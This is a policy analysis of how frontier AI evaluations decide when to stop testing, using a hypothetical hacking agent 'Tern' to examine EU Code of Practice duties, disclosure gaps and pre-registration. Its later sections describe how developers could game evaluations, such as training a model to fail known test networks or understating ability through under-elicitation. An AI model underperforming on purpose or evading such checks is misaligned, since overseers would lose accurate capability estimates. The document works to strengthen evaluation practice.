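The appendix mentions 20 business days a second time, as a period for recruiting evaluators that doesn't count as testing time. Developers must normally bring in independent outside evaluators, but they may go ahead without any if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The appendix gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search.

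### Written triggers for starting a test

Appendix 3 states no condition for ending a test. A developer could meet every duty in it and stop testing when results plateau, when the budget runs out or on a scheduled date.

The Code is much more specific about when testing must begin. Each developer must write a safety framework that describes and justifies "trigger points" for lighter tests during a model's development and use. These points can depend on elapsed time, the computation used in training, the number of people with access, or new tools. The lighter tests may be fully automated and don't have to meet the standards of Appendix 3. If the test results or incident reports warrant it, the developer must test more widely or deeply, or carry out a full assessment. Developers must always carry out a full assessment before release.

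Developers must state in advance what will trigger testing, but not what will allow them to stop. They must also do open-ended testing, which has no natural end point, to look for unexpected behaviour and the limits of what a model can do.

In practice, the process ends with a decision about risk. Developers may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable after adding a safety margin. Otherwise they must restrict the model or strengthen its protections, and assess it again. The margin has to allow for later improvements in capability and for under-elicitation, and developers may consider how accurate similar assessments have been. A developer that stops early should therefore need a larger margin. For Tern, which is five networks below its threshold, even a modest increase would change the decision. But the Code has no formula relating the size of the margin to the effort spent, so a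 developer can test briefly and still claim that a small margin is enough.

Developers must also tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their reasons for going ahead. They have to update the assessment if, for example, the model gets new tools, users can run it with more computation, or much better evaluation methods appear. For their most capable models, they must update it at least every six months, with a few exceptions. If someone published a scaffold that took Tern past 50 networks, its developer couldn't rely on tests from the previous spring, even if it had tested properly with the scaffolds available then.

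### The American draft

The United States has taken a softer approach. On 30 January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released an initial draft of NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark tests of language models and AI agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. They cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST invited comments until 31 March and asked, among other things, which practices were established and which were only emerging.

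According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) by The Box Commons, a little-known organisation, the NIST draft covers agents' budgets in tokens, time and cost, and stopping conditions for open-ended tasks. If so, it is more direct about stopping than Appendix 3. But the guidance is voluntary, so an evaluator who ignores it breaks no rule. It also concerns automated tests, where software can enforce a limit on each run. Such a limit doesn't determine how long people should keep rewriting prompts between runs, or how long a human red team should search.

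International guidance has a similar gap. The International Network excludes tests of agents from its July 2026 advice, although it notes that many of the practices it recommends apply to them. It refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and METR's example protocol for questions such as how to design a scaffold or configure a sandbox. An evaluator of Tern, an agent, would have to combine several voluntary documents to get complete instructions. On 24 November 2026, NIST requested comments on another, a draft titled *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much better people perform a task with a system's help (uplift).

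### When the calendar ends an outside test

Outside evaluators seldom decide when their testing starts or ends, because the developer decides when the model is ready for them and when it goes on sale. Under the Code, developers must give outside evaluators adequate time on the same terms as their own staff, so the example of 20 business days applies to both.

Suppose an outside team gets 20 working days with Tern. It needs six to connect Tern to its software and four at the end to analyse the results and write the report. That leaves ten days, enough for two five-day rounds of improvement, in which the team changes the prompts or tools, runs the tests and reads the records. If the team loses three days to a faulty connection, it has time for only one round. If the developer supplies a new version of Tern on day 12, the team can't complete a round on that version, which is the one the public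 will use.

A missing round can matter a lot. The last round that Tern's own evaluators completed added 11 networks to the development score, and the final score was five short of the threshold. The outside team might report 44 networks and call the result "below the threshold", but its evidence would show only that it had not reached the threshold by day 20.

Some evaluators work much faster. Irregular's usual window of 48 to 72 hours may be long enough to run finished tests, but it leaves little time to discover that the tests are faulty or that the model needs a different scaffold. Longer reviews can be limited in other ways, as when Anthropic cut evidence from METR's review.

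A contract could reduce these problems by counting days of working access instead of calendar days. The count would pause whenever the connection failed and start over if the developer replaced the model. Developers would object that they couldn't then fix a release date, which would be a fair complaint for a small update. But when a model is a few points below a threshold, delaying the release to finish the test seems reasonable.

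Outside testing can continue after release. Under the Code, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the models' reasoning. They can't block publication of a finding for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as findings that would themselves increase the risk. They also promise not to sue or otherwise retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. Evaluators can then find problems they missed before release, but by that time criminals may also have access to the model.

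A developer can skip outside testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that qualifies as a reference. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. This spares developers from repeating expensive tests on minor models. However, a model may also score no higher than its predecessor because it was under-elicited. If Tern's predecessor solved 20 networks with a good scaffold and Tern solves 18 with a plain prompt, Tern looks safer only because its evaluators tried less hard. This comparison would break the Code's rules, which require the benchmarks to meet its elicitation standards, but the violation may go unnoticed without outside evaluators.

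### What the regulator sees

Before release, developers must send the AI Office a Model Report. It must explain how they conducted and scored each relevant evaluation, how they elicited the model, and what access and other resources they gave their own teams and outside evaluators. It must also compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when the model is "fully elicited", although no developer can prove that a model has been fully elicited.

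The report includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are a weak check on why a model failed. Eight of Tern's 100 development runs ended because Tern was waiting for permission from a person who wasn't there. A random sample of five runs would include at least one of these only about 35% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it may not know to. Developers must also send any individual runs that make a real difference to understanding the risk, but they choose which runs those are.

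If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days after the deadline. It must immediately supply an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and any major changes in the risks, but that report doesn't have to describe how it elicited the model. Tern could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the regulator learned how many tokens or staff its evaluators had.

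The list of contents does not separately require a reason for stopping or an account of discarded set-ups. Developers do have to keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessment and provide the information if the AI Office asks. Ending elicitation at 45 networks should count as a key decision. But developers may compile this information from scattered records after the request arrives, when they already know how the model turned out.

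### What the public sees

The public gets less information than the regulator. Developers have to publish summaries of their Model Reports only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Most public information about testing effort comes from research papers and from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models.

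In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation with the requirements of Appendix 3. The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared the same developers' use of outside testers with the Code. Only four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) are on the Commission's list as signatories of the safety chapter, so the comparison measures the other four against a standard they never accepted. All eight models date from 2025, and several of the companies have since replaced theirs.

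The table sets the Code's reporting duties beside examples of what developers have published.

| Detail | What the AI Office gets under the Code | What the public has seen |
|---|---|---|
| Token limits | A description of how the developer elicited the model, with no figure specified | Anthropic reported flexible token limits in hacking tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. |
| Attempts | A description of how the developer ran and scored each test | Google DeepMind reported 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 of two hours for one test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. |
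| Staff time | The resources that each evaluation team received | Organisations behind six early red-teaming exercises usually disclosed crowdworkers' pay but not spending on experts. |
| Discarded set-ups | No separate requirement | Anthropic reported four poor responses among 328 prompts to Claude 2, with no count of earlier versions of the test in that figure. |
| Reason for stopping | Only on request, as a key decision | OpenAI explained that it used a separate set of exercises to decide when to stop training gpt-oss for hacking. |

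These examples come from different companies and years, so they show what developers can disclose rather than what they usually disclose. The survey by McFadyen and colleagues is better evidence of usual practice on token limits, which most of its sources didn't give. Even a disclosed detail may be hard to interpret without another. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Future of Life Institute also notes results for success within five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Readers can't tell whether that was a generous test unless they know how many tokens each attempt had.

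The Box Commons points out that evaluation results increasingly inform insurance, certification and legal compliance, and that many of the people who rely on them have no technical training. An insurer that reads "45 of 100 networks" would probably take the score as a property of Tern, and would need to be told that another round of work might have raised it.

Developers could promise in their safety frameworks to publish the missing details. METR (2025) has published an example framework that anyone may copy, with headings close to the Code's and a section on adequate resources for evaluations. METR cautions that the example isn't necessarily its idea of a perfect framework. Tern's developer could commit in the resources section to publishing the token limit, the number of runs, the hours of staff time, the number of set-ups it tried and why it stopped.

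Most of this would fit in a few lines for the test of Tern, including that the team stopped while its changes were still adding networks to the score. None of it would help anyone break into a network, so security is a poor reason to leave it out.

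## Pre-registration, and whether limits set in advance hold

If Tern's developer waits until after the test to explain why it stopped, readers can't tell whether it chose that reason before or after it saw the score. Pre-registration records the limits and planned analysis in a dated document before the test, so readers can check whether the evaluators followed them.

### What evaluators register, and when

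The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to document, review and revise their experiments, then approve them together with draft reports of the results, before they start setting up the model for testing. Drafting the reports before there are results makes evaluators decide what each result would mean. Tern's team would have to write its conclusions for scores of 30, 45 and 60 without knowing which one it would need. The Network's definition doesn't mention a public copy, so a plan that only the evaluators' own managers have seen would satisfy it.

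Carro, Burnell and colleagues give much more detailed instructions in *PREP-Eval*. Most of them are academics, and two work at the EU's AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. The protocol has six phases, and evaluators register the plan at the end of the third.

| Phase | What evaluators do | Example for Tern |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals | State the purpose, the criteria for success, the resources and the risks | Find out whether Tern solves 50 of 100 networks |
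| 2. Design | Choose the methods and specify the analysis | Simulated networks, with a protected file as the target |
| 3. Plan | Write the stages and timetable, then register everything so far | Deposit the plan in a repository that records the date |
| 4. Data collection | Run a pilot, correct any faults, then run the full test | Try two networks first, then all of them |
| 5. Analysis | Look over the data, run the planned analysis and check its assumptions | Count the solved networks and calculate the margin of error |
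| 6. Review | Draw conclusions, explain every deviation and add the final report to the registration | Explain why the team replaced a faulty scoring program |

Evaluators can make the registration public or share it only with a review board or a trusted third party. A team that often revises its plan can keep it in a version-control system, which dates each change.

Evaluators may depart from the plan at any point, as long as they record each change and explain it in the final report. They might change the procedure after a pilot, or change the analysis or even the rules for excluding data after a first look at the data. A developer could therefore look at Tern's results, decide to exclude a group of runs, and still comply with the protocol if it recorded and explained the exclusion. Readers need to know what the team had already seen when it made such a decision.

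The protocol's checklists cover much of what a stopping rule needs. Evaluators list their limits on money, time, staff and computation, note which are fixed and which could change, and write a contingency plan for each risk, such as an overrun or an inconclusive first result. But no item requires them to state the condition under which testing ends. Carro and colleagues also suggest removing sensitive or irrelevant details, such as exact timelines, from the registered copy. The timetable should stay in, because it is often the stopping rule in an elicitation test.

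One of their worked examples shows why each part of a target needs a number. They retrospectively applied the protocol to a 2023 project that searched for prompts that make GPT-3 state falsehoods. In their reconstruction, the project aimed to raise the share of false statements from about 30% to over 70% with a reasonably diverse set of prompts. The share reached 74%, but with 100 prompts the margin of error is about nine points either way, so the true share could be below 70%. The prompts also dealt mostly with a few political topics, and without a measure of diversity set in advance, nobody could say whether the team had met that part of the aim.

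### What a registered trial separates

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) registered the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* before the participants began. They registered a detailed statistical plan after the trial had started, but before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group.

Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The registered primary outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that was not statistically significant (P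 = 0.759).

The researchers then fitted statistical models that they had not planned, and they label this analysis post hoc. They pooled all five tasks to get more information from the few successes, and estimated that language models make a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes both a modest disadvantage and a large benefit.

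Without pre-registration, a team that wanted a striking finding could have led with the 1.42 figure or with the cell-culture task, in which 80% of regular attenders with language models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without (P = 0.025). That comparison was one of several, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Because they had named the primary outcome beforehand, readers know that the planned test found no difference and that the more striking figures need another trial to confirm them.

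A developer could misuse the same trial by quoting only the P-value of 0.759. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, but both groups succeeded far less often. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The registered result is therefore weak evidence that the models were harmless, and even weaker evidence that newer ones are.

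Hong and colleagues also changed the plan. They replaced the registered significance test with one better suited to small numbers. After the sessions ended, they lowered the pass mark for producing virus particles to a fifth of its original level, because they had given participants too little material to reach it. They made both changes before they knew who was in which group, so they couldn't choose changes that favoured one group. A test of a single model has no group assignments to conceal, but Tern's evaluators could get some of the same protection by having someone who hasn't seen the score approve any changes.

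### Other registered evaluations

A developer has also registered a test of its own product. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI replayed old ChatGPT conversations with a new model to predict how often it would misbehave after release. They registered the study in March 2026 and amended the registration in April, after GPT-5.4 had come out but before they looked at the outcomes.

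The data did not support one registered hypothesis, that the paper's predictions would beat the simple assumption that each kind of misbehaviour stays as common as it was with the previous model (p = 0.66). The predictions did beat those based on deliberately difficult prompts, though only just at the 5% level (p = 0.047). The abstract mentions the second comparison but not the first. Both are in the results, where a reader who knows the registered hypotheses will look for them.

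Three further works from 2026 list their deviations in unusual detail. *IatroBench* (2026) tests whether language models leave important information out of medical advice. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits how academic papers report the abilities of AI models. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) describes four studies of a language model adapted for longevity research.

| Evaluation | Registered plan | What happened |
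|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | A test for large samples and a higher pass mark for one task | The team changed both before it knew the groups |
| Williams and colleagues | Predictions from the pipeline as it stood in March | The team updated the pipeline after the model's release, before it saw the outcomes |
| *IatroBench* | A second scoring method for every response in the main phase | The team applied it to 245 of 3,600 responses in the main run |
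| *Frontier Lag* | A public log of how the team settled disputed cases | The log is available only on request |
| *What Does a Harness Repair?* | A rule that stops a run when a check fails | The team waived the rule once, for one stage |

In *IatroBench*, the researchers planned to rewrite the instructions for their second scoring method if its agreement with doctors fell below a set level. They never ran that check. Doctors reviewed 100 responses, but only seven of those had a score from the second method, so the researchers lacked the data to tell whether the rewrite was needed. Tern's plan should therefore name who will measure each trigger and on what day.

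In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, the researchers overrode a registered stopping rule after it was triggered. An automatic check on one model's reasoning setting had stopped a run, and they let the run continue while the check recorded failures. They report this as one of only two exceptions that were not mechanical. Ordinary repairs were allowed only if they left the requests to the model, the scoring and the order of the calls unchanged, and each repair needed a written note and a dry run that reproduced the earlier requests exactly. Any other change required a new registration.

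Their log gives the date, reason and governing rule for each exception, and which outputs the team had seen by then. Tern's evaluators should also record which outputs they had seen, because replacing a scoring program is a routine correction before the first run but could decide the outcome when Tern stands at 49.

### A registered plan for Tern

In 2024, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described staged testing. Automated tests come first and take a few days. If they suggest a relevant increase in a dangerous ability, staff spend one or two weeks on new attacks and on elicitation designed for that model. A large jump or another worrying result leads to several weeks of expert red-teaming, sometimes with trials on human users. The institute called this a work in progress and said it did not know how often the quick tests miss something.

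In that system, an alarming result triggers more work. This is an efficient way to choose among many risks, but a poor way to show that a model is safe, because under-elicitation produces the unremarkable scores that end the search. A plan meant to support a safety claim has to call for more testing when the score is low.

Suppose Tern's evaluators had registered the following plan before their first prompt. A run costs $10, as in the earlier examples.

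| Stage | Work | Limit | Result that triggers the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain prompt | Five runs at each of 100 development networks | $5,000 and 3 days | Tern solves fewer than 65 |
| 2. Scaffolds | The same runs with two public scaffolds and one built by the team | $15,000 and 7 days | The best scaffold solves fewer than 65 |
| 3. Repairs | Up to four rounds of changes to prompts, tools and training, with the same runs after each | $25,000 and 28 days | The score reaches a plateau or 65, or the team has used all four rounds |
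| 4. Final test | One run at each of 100 new networks, with the set-up frozen | $1,000 and 4 days | Stage 3 reached a plateau, and Tern solves fewer than 35 |
| 5. Full attack | Up to 1,500 runs at each of ten unsolved networks, picked at random | $150,000 and 8 days | Tern gets into at most one of the ten |
| 6. Wider attack | The same for 20 more unsolved networks | $300,000 and 10 days | None, because the test ends here |

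In the first three stages, the score is the average number of networks solved over the five rounds of runs, because with only one run at each network, luck can shift the score by several networks. If the score is 65 or more in the first two stages, the team goes straight to the final test. The team declares a plateau if two successive repair rounds together add fewer than five networks.

The total cap is $496,000 in computing and training costs, and 60 working days. Neither the developer nor the evaluators can raise it. A named reviewer who works for neither may extend stage 3 once, by two rounds, $10,000 and ten days, if the score is still rising or the team has lost working time to a technical fault. The request must include all the scores so far. Work beyond that needs a new registration, and the team must publish the result of the old one first.

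The abort conditions are those in the earlier table, such as contact with an address outside the simulation. They override every other rule in the plan, and the reviewer cannot waive them to meet a deadline. If the team has to abort the test, it reports the stage it had reached.

The plan also fixes the three possible conclusions:

- **At or above the threshold.** Tern solves 50 of the new networks in the final test, or the full attack suggests that the gang could bring the total to 50.
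- **Below the threshold, for this gang and for the next six months.** Stage 3 reached a plateau, and the total stays under 50 after the team has added an upper limit for what the gang could still break into and an allowance of 15 networks for later improvements.
- **Inconclusive.** This covers every other result, including an abandoned test.

If the team reaches the cap without a plateau, the conclusion is "inconclusive" rather than "safe", however low the score. The developer must then add the identity checks and monitoring, just as it would if Tern had crossed the threshold.

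The last two stages show how much testing a favourable conclusion requires. Suppose a weaker model reaches a plateau and solves 20 of the new networks, and the full attack gets into none of the ten chosen in stage 5. At 95% confidence, the gang could still get into as many as 26% of the other 80 networks, or about 21. With the allowance, the total is 56, so the evaluators can't clear the model. If the attack fails on all 30 networks, the upper limit falls to about 10%, or eight networks. The total is then 43, so the evaluators can clear the model.

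Tern would never have got that far. When the team stopped work on the prompts and tools, the development score had just risen from 38 to 49. Under the plan, that would have been the second of four repair rounds, and the score was far from a plateau, so the team would have had to continue. If the money had run out then, a final score of 45 would have been inconclusive, and the developer could not have called it a pass. A score between 35 and 49 also ends the test before the most expensive stages, because the allowance alone takes it to 50 or more.

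### Who gains from stopping, and who from going on

Carro and colleagues point out that developers have a strong incentive to make their systems look good. They can report only the benchmarks on which a model does well, or choose the most flattering comparison or analysis. In a safety test, the flattering result is often a low score, and the easiest way to get a low score is to stop testing early.

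The gap between private and public interests can be large, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose another round of work on Tern would cost the developer $100,000, mostly through delay, and has a 20% chance of taking Tern past the threshold. If Tern crosses it, the extra checks would cost the developer $1 million in sales. Without the checks, criminals would do $10 million of damage, and the developer would bear 5% of that through lawsuits and lost reputation.

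The round costs the developer an expected $300,000 ($100,000 + 20% × $1 million) and saves it an expected $100,000 (20% × 5% × $10 million), so the developer stops. For everyone together, the round prevents an expected $2 million of damage for the same $300,000, so it is well worth doing.

A spending cap does not solve this problem and may make it worse. A developer could register a budget of $5,000, spend it, and truthfully report that it had followed its plan. The plan for Tern instead imposes the same restrictions after an inconclusive result as after a bad one. So if another round costs $100,000 and has a 30% chance of leading to a clearance worth $1 million, the developer expects to gain $200,000 by continuing.

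The developer would then be tempted to produce a plateau by making little effort. Two rounds of trivial changes to a prompt's wording would add few networks and satisfy the definition. The reviewer should therefore approve the changes for each round before the team makes them, or let a second team design one of the rounds.

Stopping at the first favourable result also distorts the estimate of the model's ability. Under Pocock's boundary for five looks, evaluators can clear a model after 60 networks only if it has solved 20 or fewer (33%). If its true rate is 45%, any test that clears it at that point understates its ability by about 12 percentage points or more. For the same reason, a drug trial that stops early because the drug seems to work can exaggerate the benefit.

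An outside evaluator may have the opposite incentive. If each round costs it $5,000 and a striking discovery would bring $100,000 in new funding, it gains from continuing as long as the chance of a discovery in the next round is above 5%. Carro and colleagues note that rewards for positive, surprising findings have led researchers in psychology and physics to report selectively and to try analyses until one gives a significant result. The cap does help here, because the evaluator can keep looking at its own expense but has to present anything it finds after the cap as exploratory.

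An evaluator that depends on developers for access and contracts may also want to please them. The same organisation could search too long when it works for a charity and stop too soon when it works for the company that made the model. The plan therefore gives neither side control of the extension.

### How far a registration binds

Hong and colleagues ended their registered trial at the planned 39 sessions, even though they had far fewer successes than they expected. The limit applied only to data collection, and they also ran new analyses of the same data, which they labelled as new. *What Does a Harness Repair?* departed from its stopping rule, but it reports when and why.

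Both examples come from teams that chose to register and then described their own departures from the plan, so these cases can't show how often teams conceal deviations. To find that out, someone independent would have to compare each registration with the published work. This is harder when part of the record is private, as with the two logs that *Frontier Lag* makes available only on request.

A registration also covers only one test. Tern's evaluators could finish at the cap, register a second plan the next day and continue testing. That may be reasonable, since the UK institute has raised its own token limits as models improved. But preventing open-ended escalation requires a limit on the number of tests, or a rule that the second test must use a method unavailable for the first. The developer could likewise keep registering tests until Tern passed one, unless it had to report them all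 together.

Medicine has stronger means of enforcement. Drug companies had incentives to bury evidence that a product failed or had side effects. Most jurisdictions now require them to register their methods and analysis plans and get a regulator's approval before a trial begins. Carro and colleagues conclude from research in several fields that registration tends to reduce false positives. This is more relevant to an evaluator looking for a striking result than to a developer that hopes to find nothing, because a lower rate of false positives does not imply a lower rate of missed dangers.

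None of the registered AI evaluations compared teams that registered their elicitation with teams that didn't, so they can't show how much registration changes the result. A direct test would give many teams the same model with a hidden ability and have half of them, chosen at random, register their limits first. Researchers could then compare how often each half found the ability, how much it spent, and how often it declared the work finished while scores were still rising. The last comparison matters most for Tern because its own team made that error.

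### Exploration, new methods and gaming

Carro and colleagues argue that registration only shows which decisions evaluators made beforehand, without restricting what they try. This answers the objection, which many people raise, that elicitation is exploratory and nobody can list the right prompts before seeing how the model fails. Carro and colleagues concede that their protocol doesn't suit purely exploratory work or tests on very short timelines, which seems to rule out Irregular's usual window of 48 to 72 hours.

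The plan for Tern avoids most of this conflict because only the limits of the exploration are registered. In stage 3 the team can try whatever it likes on the development networks, as long as it keeps to the registered number of rounds, definition of a plateau and final test on new networks.

Registration takes work at the start, and a small team may resent it. But much of that work has to happen anyway, and a team that does it early may discover before spending any money that it has too few networks to reach a conclusion. According to Carro and colleagues, the UK institute has said that it uses pre-registration to speed up its evaluations. For a routine test with settled methods, one standing registration that covers every new model would probably be enough.

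A related complaint is that methods change during a test. This happened in the trial by Hong and colleagues, whose participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The trial could accommodate the new models because it compared people with and without access to the leading models of three companies, whichever those were. This design also means that nobody can attribute the result to one particular model.

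Tern's evaluators can write a similar rule for new scaffolds. If someone publishes a better scaffold on day 20, during the repair rounds, the team may use it in the next round. If it appears after the final test has begun, the team completes the test with the frozen set-up and reports the result, stating that the set-up is no longer the best public method. The team then registers a new test with the new scaffold.

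The most serious objection is that people can game a published plan. A developer that knows which networks the evaluators will use could train Tern to fail on them, or to refuse at the steps that matter. Evaluators can prevent some of this by keeping the registration hidden until the test ends, since the repository's date still proves when they wrote it. They can also publish the rules but not the tasks.

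Hong and colleagues used public random numbers to prove that they had not manipulated their random assignment. The numbers came from the Randomness Beacon, a service of the US standards institute NIST that issues new ones at fixed times. The researchers registered the times in advance and used the numbers issued then to assign people to groups. Tern's evaluators could feed such a number into the program that generates the final networks. Neither they nor the developer could then know the networks before the number was issued, and anyone with the program could check afterwards that the team had used the right networks.

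Another way to cheat is to run the test first and register it later as though it were new. Carro and colleagues say that outside feedback on the plan discourages this, because a reviewer may demand changes that can't be made to a finished study. The International Network's timing is a better safeguard for an outside evaluator, since a team that registers before it gets access to the model can't have tested it yet.

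A developer always has access to its own model, so its registration proves much less. The developer could test Tern privately in ten ways and register the plan under which Tern looked weakest. Reviewers could ask for the computer records of every earlier run on similar tasks, but the developer would control those too. When a company's own test is the only evidence that a model is below a threshold, an outside team should repeat at least the final stage on networks the developer has never seen.
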